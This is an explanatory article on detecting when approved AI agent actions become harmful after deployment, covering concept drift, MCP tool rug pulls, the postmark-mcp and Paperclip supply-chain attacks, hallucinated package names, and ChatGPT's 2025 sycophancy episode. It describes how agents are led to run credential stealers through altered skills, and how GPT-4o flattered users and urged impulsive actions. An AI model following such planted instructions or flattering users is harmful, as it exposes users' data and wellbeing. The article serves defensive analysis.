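# Detecting When Safe AI Actions Become Unsafe After Deployment

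## What it means for the safety boundary to move

Before releasing an AI system, organisations usually test it, judge which of its actions are safe, and write permissions or filters to match. That judgment depends partly on things outside the system: the software it connects to, the people who use it or try to abuse it, and the circumstances in which its actions take effect. Any of these can change after release, so an action that passed every test can become harmful even though the system performs it exactly as before.

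Several fields study how to notice such changes, and they developed mostly separately. Statisticians began studying how to detect changes in a stream of data in the 1920s and 1930s, for industrial quality control, as *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) recounts. Machine-learning researchers work on much the same problem under the name "concept drift", usually to keep a model's predictions accurate. Monitoring AI systems already in use is a newer practice. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues drew on three workshops and 87 papers. They found that practitioners had no trusted standards for monitoring and were often unsure what to measure.

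### The same email in March and in June

Take an AI agent, meaning a language model that carries out tasks by calling other programs. A company lets it send email through a tool that an outside developer maintains. In March a clerk asks the agent to send an invoice to a customer. The agent fills in the address and the text, calls the tool, and the customer gets the invoice. In May the developer releases a new version that also sends a hidden copy of every message to the developer's own server. In June the clerk makes the same request, the agent issues the same call, character for character, and the tool returns the same confirmation, but now a stranger has the invoice too. (The example is close to a real case of September 2025, when, as The Hacker News (2025) reported, one changed line made an email tool copy every message to its developer.)

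Some notation makes the change precise. Write p_t(a, x) for the probability that action a, taken in situation x at time t, causes harm. Write ε for the highest probability of harm that the organisation will tolerate. The safe set in situation x at time t is then

S_t(x) = { a : p_t(a, x) ≤ ε },

and the safety boundary is the line between the actions in this set and all the others. The boundary moves when p_t(a, x) crosses ε while a and x stay the same.

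Suppose the company tolerates one harmful message in 2,000, so ε = 0.0005. In March, sending an invoice causes harm about once in 100,000 times, perhaps because of a mistyped address. In June, the probability of harm is close to 1. A smaller change might not move the boundary. If the risk had risen from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, the action would be ten times as dangerous but still within the limit.

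*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) gives a similar condition for systems that learn by trial and error in a "nonstationary" environment, one whose probabilities or rules change over time. It also lets the tolerated probability, ε, change. A company that lowers ε shrinks its safe set too, but it does so deliberately and on a known date, so nobody needs a detector to notice. The difficult case is when the goal and the tolerance stay fixed but the risk changes.

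Whether a boundary moves "while x stays the same" depends on what the description of the situation includes. If the company had recorded the tool's exact code as part of the situation, June would have been a different situation from March, and no boundary would have moved. Tomashevskiy handles this with a hidden variable, the "context", which affects how much harm an action does and which the system can only estimate. On this reading, a boundary moves when something that affects harm changes and the description of the situation leaves it out. Better records can therefore make some movements visible. A company can log a fingerprint of a tool's code with every call, but it has no comparable way to record what attackers have learned since last month.

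### Other changes that raise the rate of harm

A company that only counts harmful messages cannot tell a moving boundary from several other problems. The overall rate of harm is

R_t = Σ_x q_t(x) · p_t(π_t(x), x),

where q_t(x) is the share of requests that present situation x and π_t(x) is the action the system takes there. Any of the three terms can push the total up.

Suppose 99% of requests are routine and cause harm once in 100,000 messages. In the other 1%, the agent sends confidential files to unfamiliar addresses, which causes harm once in 100 messages. The company sees about 1.1 harmful messages per 10,000. If the share of confidential requests grows to 10%, the rate rises to about 10 per 10,000. If the mix stays the same but routine messages start causing harm once in 1,000, it rises to about 11. These two rates are nearly the same, but the remedies differ. Sending the confidential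 files was already over the limit in March, so a correct rule from March, properly enforced, would have handled the growth in these requests, but no rule from March covers the routine messages that have become harmful.

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard names for this distinction. "Virtual drift" is a change in the inputs a system meets, and "real drift" is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Both are forms of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system meets now and the data on which its developers trained or tested it. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists other names for real drift, including "concept shift", "conditional shift" and "population drift". A monitor can detect virtual drift from the inputs alone, but detecting real drift typically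 requires knowing the outcomes. When the outcome is harm, a moving boundary is real drift that crosses a limit, so detecting it typically requires knowing which messages did harm.

The system's own behaviour can also change. In the example, an update might lead the agent to attach a whole folder where it used to attach one file. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a more continuous change in an imaginary coding assistant that keeps learning from its users. Users who object to a refusal often turn out to have a legitimate purpose, so the assistant gradually refuses less, and its earlier test results no longer describe its behaviour. The article contrasts this with a frozen model, whose evaluation stays valid until the next update. This is right about the model's behaviour, but the effects of that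 behaviour can change even when the model doesn't, as happened with the agent that sent the June email, which was frozen throughout.

Some related work also concerns systems that approach a boundary that may not move. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) discusses the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's observation that systems tend to migrate toward higher risk, especially when cost pressure dominates. *SafetyDrift* (2026) studies this movement within a single task, where an agent gathers data and uses capabilities step by step until it is close to a violation. In the notation above, x changes at every step.

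"Constraint drift" is the related term whose name is most likely to cause confusion. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, use it for a safety rule that loses its "operational force" as work passes between agents, memories and tools. In one example, an instruction not to delete files outside the login module is summarised, and the next agent works from "clean up irrelevant files". They also replayed 4,979 recorded runs of multi-agent systems. A filter on final outputs cut leaks there from 27.2% of runs to 2.9%, while leaks through messages between the agents stayed at 68.8%. The rule against disclosure was correct throughout, but nothing enforced it on those messages.

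When the safety boundary moves, a rule can be out of date even if it arrives intact and every agent obeys it. The remedy that Li, Ma and colleagues propose shows how the two problems differ. They would store each rule as a signed record with a scope, a version and an expiry date, and check it before every critical action. Such a system could preserve the rule "this email tool is approved" from March to June even if the tool had become unsafe in between. The expiry date and the power to revoke a rule would help, but somebody would still have to know what date to set and when to revoke the rule.

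### Direction and speed

The safe set can shrink, as in the email case, or grow, as when the developer of a leaky tool repairs it and a ban on the tool is no longer needed. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) notes that a fixed limit may become unsafe or needlessly strict as conditions change. Often the same movement makes some choices unsafe and others safe. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) presents a small artificial problem in which the safe choices form a disc of constant size that slides back and forth every 50 steps, so choices leave the set at one edge while others enter at the opposite edge. The starting choice is safe at step 0, unsafe at step 30, safe again at step 100 and unsafe at step 170. SafeOpt, an older algorithm,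 goes wrong on this problem because it assumes that its starting point always stays safe.

Their own algorithm lets the safe set shrink. In a case study of three gas compressors, its safe set contained 73.9% fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's, but covered 40% less of the truly safe region.

Changes also differ in speed and in whether they recur. A sudden change happens at a single moment, called the change point, as when every customer receives the altered tool at once. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the example of the COVID-19 pandemic's effect on consumer behaviour. In a gradual change, the old and new states coexist for a while before the new one takes over. In an incremental change, one state shifts continuously into another, without a period in which both coexist. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of credit card fraud, whose patterns shift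 over time. Some researchers treat incremental change as a type of gradual change, and for most purposes the distinction matters little. A recurring change returns to an earlier state, as the seasons do. For example, emailing a company's quarterly figures to an outsider may be harmful until the company publishes them and harmless afterwards, and this cycle repeats every quarter.

Gradual change has a consequence for safety that is easy to miss. Suppose the altered email tool reaches customers over a month, and let λ_t be the share of calls that go to the new version at time t. Then

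p_t = (1 − λ_t) · p_old + λ_t · p_new.

With p_old = 0.00001 and p_new close to 1, the risk crosses the limit ε = 0.0005 once λ_t reaches about 0.0005, or one call in 2,000. That could well happen on the first day, in which case the boundary would have moved almost a month before the change was complete.

### Four sources of change

- Tools: a developer or an intruder alters a program, or a set of instructions that an agent loads, after someone has approved it.
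- Adversaries: attackers find a new way to phrase a request or disguise an attack, and a filter that used to stop them lets them through.
- Users: other people start sending the same requests, and one participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues report said that the stakes differ if those people are children or doctors.
- The world: a fact changes, for instance when a manufacturer recalls a medicine that the system still recommends.

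The sources overlap, since an attacker may well alter a tool. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of AI agent testing, finds three recurring things to monitor: an agent's memory and retrieved documents, the versions of its tools, and its environment or workload. It adds that a monitor should distinguish an attack from an ordinary loss of function.

### Why one number cannot score a detector

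Detection delay is the time, or the number of interactions, between a change and the alarm that reports it. A false alarm is an alarm when nothing has changed. The average run length is the average number of observations between false alarms in an unchanged system. Shortening the detection delay usually makes false alarms more frequent. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a stream of random numbers whose average rises at observation 500 by a tenth of the numbers' standard deviation, too little to see in a plot. A standard test with its alarm threshold at 2 caught the change after 60 observations. A threshold of 1 would have caught it sooner, but it would also have raised a false alarm at observation 112. A delay of 60 observations lasts two months if the system is observed once a day, but only one second if it is observed 60 times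 a second.

Safety also depends on how much harm occurs before the alarm, which the detection delay alone doesn't measure. Suppose a monitor sounds its alarm at the fifth confirmed harmful message. If every message leaks something harmful, the alarm comes after five messages. If only one in 1,000 does, it comes after about 5,000 on average. The second delay is a thousand times longer, but the same number of people are harmed. Counting harmful messages can also mislead, because leaking a password does more harm than leaking a lunch invitation. False alarms also do damage by stopping useful work and leading people to ignore the monitor.

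Combining all this into one score tends to hide some failures. Cerqueira and colleagues criticise an earlier combined score because a detector with an unacceptable delay can still get a perfect score. Their own timing measure leaves out changes that the detector missed, so they advise reading it alongside the share of changes detected. They also count an alarm as correct if it comes at any point during a gradual change or within a set period after its end. That rule is reasonable for deciding when to retrain a model, but for the email tool that spreads over a month, an alarm on the last day would count as correct even though the risk passed ε weeks earlier.

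These measures all depend on someone eventually learning which actions did harm. That evidence often comes late or never. A thief, for example, may use a stolen invoice months after the leak. True outcomes are frequently delayed, costly or unavailable, according to research cited by Rao and colleagues, who also note that users may not report a problem if reporting is a burden or if they don't know they can. In the real email case, the assistant received only signs of success, as the security company Koi pointed out.

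Evidence can also be available for only one of two decisions. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) uses the standard example of a bank, which finds out whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) analyses a version of the problem, known to theorists by that name, in which the learner discovers the truth only after giving one of two possible answers. An email agent is in the same position, because when it blocks a message it never learns whether sending it would have done harm. If the safe set shrinks, the agent keeps taking an action that has become harmful, and evidence may accumulate as people are harmed. If the set grows, the agent keeps blocking an action that has become safe, and its own records contain no evidence of the change.

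## Tools and skills that turn harmful after approval

When a developer or an intruder alters a tool, some file usually differs from the approved version, so a company can compare the two and find the change before the agent's next call, without waiting for evidence of harm. But many systems don't make this comparison, and others compare the wrong thing.

### How an approval goes out of date

The check-to-use gap is the interval between the inspection of something and its use, during which it can change. Security engineers know the problem as "time of check to time of use". With an agent's tool it typically unfolds like this:

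1. Someone inspects the tool. They may read its description, run a scanner over it or just look at how many people use it.
2. They approve it, and the software files the approval under the tool's name.
3. The developer, or an intruder, changes the content behind the name.
4. The agent calls the tool again. The software finds an approval under that name and lets the call through.

No component has malfunctioned. The person approved particular content, but the record holds only a name.

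Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) catalogues 38 threats to systems that use the protocol and describes the protocol's three roles. The host is the application a person uses, such as Claude Desktop. A server is a program that offers tools, such as one for sending email, and may run on the user's machine or someone else's. A client runs inside the host and manages the connection to one server.

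The server sends the client a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the inputs the tool accepts. The model chooses a tool based on these entries, and the client passes the call to the server, which runs the code. The model receives the entry but not the code. Shen and colleagues point out that MCP does not require a server to prove who runs it or that its content is unaltered.

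Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, call a malicious change after approval a "rug pull" and give an invented example. A user approves version 1.0 of a tool called Daily Wallpaper, which needs permission to use the internet and change the desktop picture. Weeks later, its provider alters the code on the server so that the tool also searches the user's documents for financial keywords and uploads what it finds. The tool is still labelled version 1.0, and clients typically don't recheck a tool's full definition before each call, so the user isn't asked to approve the change.

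According to tianpan.co's *The MCP Tool List Grew Mid-Session* (2026), an MCP server that can change its tool list should notify its clients of changes, and they should then fetch the list again. But several popular client packages store a copy of the list by default, because long tool descriptions are expensive to send to a model every time. A client may also miss or ignore the notification. Even a client that handled every notification correctly would gain little protection, since an attacker who alters a tool has no reason to announce the change.

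The July 28 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) removed sessions, and tool lists no longer vary between connections. An inspector and a user who request the tool list from a compliant server at the same time should therefore get the same one, but the list can still change later.

### Fifteen clean versions in two days

The email example is based on a real package, postmark-mcp, on the JavaScript package registry npm. Its name suggested that it came from the email service Postmark, which said it had nothing to do with the package. Koi, which discovered the attack, reported that the attacker had taken the code of Postmark's genuine tool from GitHub and published it under the same name. Koi counted 15 clean versions before version 1.0.16 added the hidden copy. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the package's entry in a public database, also puts the change at that version.

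Accounts differ on how long the package had been clean. Koi described it as part of developers' daily workflow and warned that such a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it turns harmful. But Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first version to September 15, 2025 and the last, 1.0.18, to September 17. The Hacker News also says version 1.0.16 was released on September 17. By these dates, the package was clean for about two days.

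The download figures fit the shorter account. The Hacker News reports 1,643 total downloads and Koi reports 1,500 a week, which together imply a little over a week on the registry. The 15 releases were published over two days, so they were not evidence of long, reliable service.

By September 25 the package was gone from npm. Koi said the developer deleted it after Koi asked for an explanation. Copies that people had already installed kept running and sending email to the attacker.

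### Paperclip, July 2026

Agent skills are packages of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to do a task. The company Vercel runs a public registry of them called skills.sh. *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, by the security firm Zenity Labs, describes an attacker who copied the skills of an AI tool called Paperclip, waited for the copies to become popular, and then altered them.

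- July 2: The attacker registers a web address and a GitHub organisation with names close to the real ones, and copies the entire Paperclip project.
- July 5: skills.sh shows the first installs of the copied skills, with 2,264 for one of them. The skill files are still identical to the genuine ones.
- July 6: The attacker adds malicious code to the program in the surrounding repository, but leaves the skill documents clean.
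- July 11: The attacker puts an altered setup document in seven places among the skills. It directs agents to download and run a program that steals passwords and access keys. The same day, the skills are eighth on the registry's trending list.
- July 13 and July 20: The attacker publishes two packages containing similar stealing code on PyPI, the main registry for Python software. Researchers catch the first in under two hours and the second within one hour.
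- July 30: The attacker adds another way for the malicious code to start.
- August 1: Late in the day, Zenity Labs notices the skills, which are still trending.
- August 2: Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, remove the skills, listings and repositories within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs.

Someone who inspected the skills between July 5 and July 10 would have found faithful copies of legitimate documents. Even after July 11, the main skill files described ordinary tasks. The harmful instruction was in the setup document, which an agent was supposed to open only when it needed to install or start Paperclip.

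The registry had counted more than 1.7 million installs of these skills by August 2. Vercel counts installs, not people, and the total combines several skills that shared a repository and referred to one another, so one user could be counted many times. An agent also may not have followed the harmful instruction after a skill was installed. Zenity Labs doesn't know how many people the attack affected.

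### Why PyPI was faster

The same attacker went unnoticed for three weeks on skills.sh, even though it had scanners, and for less than two hours on another registry. Snyk describes an automatic scan that starts when someone installs a new skill, and skills.sh displays combined audit results from Snyk and two other services.

Outside researchers regularly scan PyPI's packages for malware and report it through a dedicated channel, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). Since 2024, any user has also been able to report a project as malware. Reports from trusted researchers carry extra weight and can trigger an automatic quarantine. In its review of the previous year, PyPI (2025) said it had received more than 2,000 malware reports and handled 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day.

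The researchers also share their findings. OSV's *MAL-2026-10484* (2026), the public entry for the attacker's first PyPI package, combines reports from Amazon's scanner and an independent researcher that were timestamped nine minutes apart. OSV published the entry the same day, so other security tools could use it.

Changes are also easier to notice on PyPI because an altered package arrives as a new numbered release, which gives scanners a new file to examine. The Paperclip skills kept the same listings while the attacker changed the files behind them. If the scanners examined each skill only when it was new, they examined clean files.

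The PyPI packages also contained the code that did the stealing, whereas the skills contained a written instruction to fetch it from elsewhere. Scanners still judge such instructions inconsistently. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* cites research in which seven major scanners agreed on fewer than one in 500 of their combined warnings.

The comparison makes PyPI look better than it should, because both of the attacker's packages there were malicious from their first recorded release and never had a clean period in which to gain trust. A fairer test is LiteLLM, an established Python package with 15 to 20 million installs a week. In 2026, attackers obtained a publishing credential and released versions containing malware. PyPI received the first report after 1 hour and 19 minutes and quarantined the package 1 hour and 12 minutes later. A similar attack on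 the package telnyx lasted 3 hours and 42 minutes. PyPI can therefore catch a harmful change to a trusted package quickly, at least when many people are watching that package.

Even so, users downloaded the malicious LiteLLM versions more than 119,000 times in the two and a half hours before the quarantine. Exposure can also continue after discovery. Downloads of the attacker's two PyPI packages continued until July 26, although Zenity Labs doesn't say who or what was downloading them.

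### A name that nobody owned

In the cases so far, someone altered a file. An unchanged instruction can also become dangerous if it refers to something that a stranger can take over.

On January 14, 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security firm Aikido registered the npm package name react-codeshift. Nobody had published a package under that name, but 237 GitHub repositories already contained instructions for AI agents to install it. Eriksen traced the name in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* to a language model that had apparently merged the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. In October 2025, a contributor had added 47 model-written skills to a repository, with no sign of human review, and at least two of them recommended the nonexistent package. Other people then copied the repository. One user put the skill into more than 30 of their projects,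 and someone translated it into Japanese.

Until January 14, an agent that followed the instruction got an error message. From then on, it would run whatever the name's owner published. Eriksen published an empty placeholder, so the action stayed harmless, but an attacker who had registered the name first could have made it harmful in minutes. In the notation of the previous section, p_t(a, x) would then have jumped from almost 0 to nearly 1 without any change to the skill, the agent or the request.

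Eriksen then watched the download counts. A newly claimed name usually gets 60 to 100 downloads on the first day, from registry mirrors and security scanners, and none afterwards. This one got about 74 on the first day and one to four a day for the next five days. Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents following the skills. That is plausible, though download counts don't show who made the requests.

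Many websites now publish files that explain their contents to AI agents, and these files can have the same problem as skills. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported that researchers had examined 6,214 web domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. On 120 of them, such files pointed to packages or web addresses that nobody had registered. The researchers registered some of these names and published packages that would contact them when installed. Within an hour they received a connection from a Fortune 500 company's systems, and later from a few dozen more.

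A skill can point to a web page as well as to a package. According to The Next Web, the security firm AIR demonstrated in June 2026 that the page's owner can change it after scanners have cleared the skill.

### Which defence detects which change

The usual defences protect against different parts of the problem. The table shows whether each would have avoided or revealed the changes described above.

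| Defence | New release (postmark-mcp) | Altered document (Paperclip) | New owner of a name (react-codeshift) | Rewritten web page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | Yes, by keeping the old release | Only if the pin refers to fixed content | No | No |
| Hash of description and schema | No | Not designed for skills | No | No |
| Hash of every file | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Signed definition and renewed approval | Only if the developer declares the change | Only if extended to skills | No | No |
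| Run in isolation | If testers inspect the outgoing mail | If the agent opens the document | Once the owner publishes something harmful | If the run comes after the change |

Version pinning means requesting a specific version of a package instead of the newest one. A user who had pinned postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would not have received the code that added the hidden copy. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs were unpinned, which is why the malicious versions spread so fast. But a package's owner may be able to attach the same version number to different content. PyPI advises developers to identify code on GitHub by a fingerprint of its contents rather than by a tag, because a project's owner can move a tag.

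Pinning also blocks fixes, so users eventually have to upgrade. PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that refuses any release younger than, say, three days. A three-day cooldown would have blocked the malicious LiteLLM and telnyx releases, which PyPI quarantined within hours. It would not have been long enough for postmark-mcp, because the first public warnings came about eight days after the harmful release. A similar wait for skills would have ended well before anyone noticed Paperclip. A cooldown protects users only if somebody else finds the problem while they wait. It can also delay urgent security fixes, so some update tools bypass it when a release fixes a known flaw.

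### What a hash covers

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing one character gives a different fingerprint, and with a secure hash function it's practically impossible to construct another file with the same fingerprint. At approval, the company calculates h = H(c_0), where H is the hash function and c_0 is the approved content. Before a later call at time t, it calculates H(c_t) from the current content, c_t, and allows the call only if the result equals h. Unlike a monitor that counts harmful outcomes, this check can stop the first harmful call.

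The value of checking a tool for changes after approval depends on what the check covers. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* describes software that sits between agents and their tools. It stores a hash of each tool's description and schema and raises a "drift alert" when the schema no longer matches the stored one. This check would catch a server that rewrites its description to mislead the model, but it would have missed the change to postmark-mcp, an email server. Snyk compared the code of versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18 and found that the only notable difference was a hidden recipient added in the code that prepares each message. The inputs visible to the model had not changed, and the altered server still reported its version to clients as 1.0.0.

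A hash of all the package's files would have changed with the new release. In the Paperclip case, the date of the alarm would also have depended on which files were hashed. A hash of the whole repository would have changed on July 6, when the attacker put malicious code into the surrounding program. A hash of the skill folders alone would have changed on July 11, and a hash of one main skill file might not have changed.

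No such choice helps with a remote page. Let r_t be everything that a skill or tool fetches from elsewhere while it runs. The agent's behavior depends on both c_t and r_t, but the hash comparison shows only that c_t = c_0. If a skill directs an agent to a setup page, the page's address is part of c and hasn't changed, but the page's text is part of r, and its owner can rewrite it at any time. The same applies to react-codeshift, because the skill contained only the package's name.

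One remedy is to include the outside content a skill relies on in what the company inspects. The company can save the setup page when it inspects the skill, have the agent read the saved copy and block access to the original. Developers can use a lock file to do much the same for packages. The file lists each package an application may install, together with its hash. An agent restricted to such a list could not have installed react-codeshift, whoever owned it. But a skill whose purpose is to fetch today's prices or the latest documentation can't work from a saved copy. According to The Next Web, Anthropic warns in its documentation about skills that fetch outside content, because that content can change after the skill is vetted.

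Harmless changes also trigger alerts. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* gives the example of a routine update in which a maintainer rewords three tool descriptions. Each one triggers an alert, and the hashes can't be used to tell the update from an attack. Such alerts are infrequent because clients request tool lists only a handful of times per session, but someone still has to read the new version and decide whether it's safe.

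### Signatures and renewed approval

Bhatt and colleagues propose an extension to MCP, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), that combines hashes with signatures. A tool's provider writes a definition containing its name, description, schema, version and required permissions, then signs it with a secret key. The client checks the signature with the matching public key. If the signature is valid, the client looks up the version the user approved earlier. If the version number is the same but the hash differs, the client reports tampering and prompts the user to approve the tool again. The user must also approve any newer version. If the server offers an older version, the client can allow it, warn the user or block it, depending on the company's policy. After each approval, the client stores the new version number, hash and permissions.

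A signature shows who issued a definition and that nobody has altered it since, so a client can reject definitions from an impostor who lacks the provider's key. But it doesn't show that the provider is honest. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed version 1.0.16 like any other release, and anyone who steals a provider's key can sign whatever they like.

There is also a gap between a tool's definition and its code. To narrow it, Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the definition include a hash of the tool's API contract, the formal description of the requests that a server accepts and the answers it returns. A provider who changed the contract would then have to issue a new version. But a server can start keeping a copy of every email without changing the contract, and the contract might not change in the wallpaper example either. Bhatt and colleagues also propose a separate policy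 program that would check each action as it happens. It could stop a wallpaper tool from opening the documents folder, but it would be less help with an email tool, which has to read the messages it sends.

Renewed approval adds a human decision, which people may not make carefully. Eriksen remarks that most people would accept a prompt to install an unfamiliar package, and Shen and colleagues include "consent fatigue" among their 38 threats. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the approval process needs careful design and the scheme depends on wide adoption by the makers of tools and clients. The scheme was still not part of the standard protocol in the summer of 2026. In *MCPS*, an Internet-Draft dated August 21, Sharif (2026) proposed signed tool definitions as a separate layer around existing MCP messages.

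### Watching a skill run

Zenity Labs found the altered Paperclip skills by running a large batch of skills in isolation, which security researchers call detonation. The tester gives an agent a disposable computer with no real secrets on it, asks it to use the skill, and records which files it opens and which network addresses it contacts. During these runs, Zenity Labs saw the skills deliver the malicious program and the program collect credentials.

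The method can reveal a harmful change on a remote page, because the agent fetches the page as it would in ordinary use. It can also show that new code is harmful, whereas a hash shows only that the code is new. But it reveals only what happens during the test. For example, if a tester had asked the Paperclip skills to organise some tasks on a computer where Paperclip was already running, the agent might never have opened the setup document. A page that was harmless during the test can also change later.

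Testers therefore have to repeat the run, and how often they do so limits how quickly they can detect a change. Suppose they test a skill every d days, a harmful change comes at a random moment between tests, and each later test triggers the harmful behaviour with probability q. The average detection delay is then

d · (1/q − 1/2) days.

If a company tests weekly and every test triggers the behaviour, the average delay before detection is 3.5 days. If each test has only a 50% chance of triggering it, the average rises to 10.5 days. The company can catch changes to the skill's own files sooner by comparing hashes before every use and running a new test whenever they differ. A change to a remote page doesn't alter those hashes, so the company has to test on a schedule or check the page each time the agent fetches it.

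## Actions that become harmful because users or the world change

Hashes can reveal changes to a tool's files, but not changes in who uses a system, in the facts its actions depend on, or in what attackers know. Some organisations have found such changes in their own records, while others learned of them only from outsiders.

### ChatGPT's new model and its new uses

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because the chatbot had become too agreeable. The company was also starting to notice that people were using ChatGPT differently, but it took much longer to respond to this change.

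OpenAI released a new version of its GPT-4o model on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. One likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together with other changes, it seems to have weakened the main training signal that had been limiting this behaviour.

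Before launch, automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy, the tendency to please. The company gave more weight to the users' response and launched the model. The problem was clear by Sunday, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

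In this case the system's own behaviour changed. The same message x now received a different reply, π_t(x) in the notation of the first section. OpenAI could undo the change because it still had the previous version.

Restoring the old model did not address the other change, which was in how people used ChatGPT. They had begun to ask it for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a main focus. A reply that used to be safe can become dangerous when different people send the same message. Suppose someone writes that they have barely slept for two days, are full of ideas and want to keep going. An encouraging reply may do no harm to a student finishing an essay, but it could endanger someone at the start of a manic episode.

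Like the risk of the email tool that spread over a month, the risk of the encouraging answer is a weighted average, where the weight, v_t, is the share of people sending this message who are in such a crisis. If the answer harms one person in 100,000 outside a crisis and one in 20 within it, its risk exceeds the earlier limit, ε = 0.0005, once v_t passes about 1%. If the share grows from 0.5% to 2%, the boundary has moved, although the model's words are identical. A company that knew each user's condition could treat the two groups as different situations, and then only the mix of requests would have changed, but a chatbot often has only the text to go on.

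### How much a chat log reveals

Four months later, in August, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation got longer. The model might first direct a suicidal user to a hotline and then, many messages later, give an answer the safeguards should have prevented.

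A safe action can become harmful without any update to the model, because the situation x changes with every message. If users start having longer conversations, more conversations will reach the length at which protection is weaker. A company can easily detect that shift by counting messages in its logs, but it is harder to detect which users are in distress. OpenAI reported that harmful content sometimes got through because its classifier, the program that sorts content by risk, had underestimated how serious the content was.

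In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. Another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, though the groups overlap. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had reported 500 million weekly users that spring, so 0.15% would be 750,000 people.

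The estimates describe a single period, so they don't show whether the shares had grown. OpenAI also warned that later figures might not be comparable, because it keeps revising its definitions and methods. It may not be able to tell whether a change in the figures reflects a real trend or those revisions.

Rare events make this worse. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a million messages, a classifier that caught 99% of such messages and wrongly flagged 1% of all others would flag 99 real cases and 9,999 false ones. If the number of real cases doubled, the total flagged would rise by only about 1%, from 10,098 to about 10,196. An increase in the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.01% would have about the same effect. The company would need people to review a sample of the flagged conversations to tell which had happened. Even that might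 not settle it, since the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

The log also ends when the user closes the conversation, so it can include a plan to do something dangerous but usually doesn't show whether the person carried it out.

OpenAI's response to the change in use took months. In September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced plans to send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and to add parental controls within a month. By late October, the company had updated the default model and estimated that responses falling short of its standards had become 65–80% less common. In August, it had suggested letting users name a person whom ChatGPT could alert in a crisis, but it did not begin to offer this until May 7, 2026, when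 it published *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).

The attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, disputing that the product had been safe to begin with. Their main allegation, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that the company claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The complaints cite dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, and responses that promoted suicide or violence or failed to discourage them. The states also allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitated emotion to make users dependent. If so, OpenAI partly caused the growth in personal use and could have foreseen the risk.

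These are allegations, and the eight suits are not eight independent investigations, because the states share lawyers and the complaints contain long identical passages. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had introduced parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, and that it would keep strengthening them with experts' help.

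### A sepsis alarm during Covid

In an older case, the University of Michigan Hospital used a model from the health-software company Epic Systems to warn staff about patients who might be developing sepsis, a reaction to infection that can damage organs within hours. In 2021, Samuel Finlayson and colleagues wrote in the New England Journal of Medicine that the hospital had to switch the model off in April 2020. Nobody had updated the model, but it was raising spurious alerts because the pandemic had changed the hospital's patient population.

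Before the pandemic, it was reasonable to call a nurse whenever a sepsis model's score passed its threshold. Covid can also cause fever and rapid breathing, which are signs of sepsis, so the same score probably became weaker evidence of sepsis. Unnecessary alerts can cause harm because they take nurses away from other patients.

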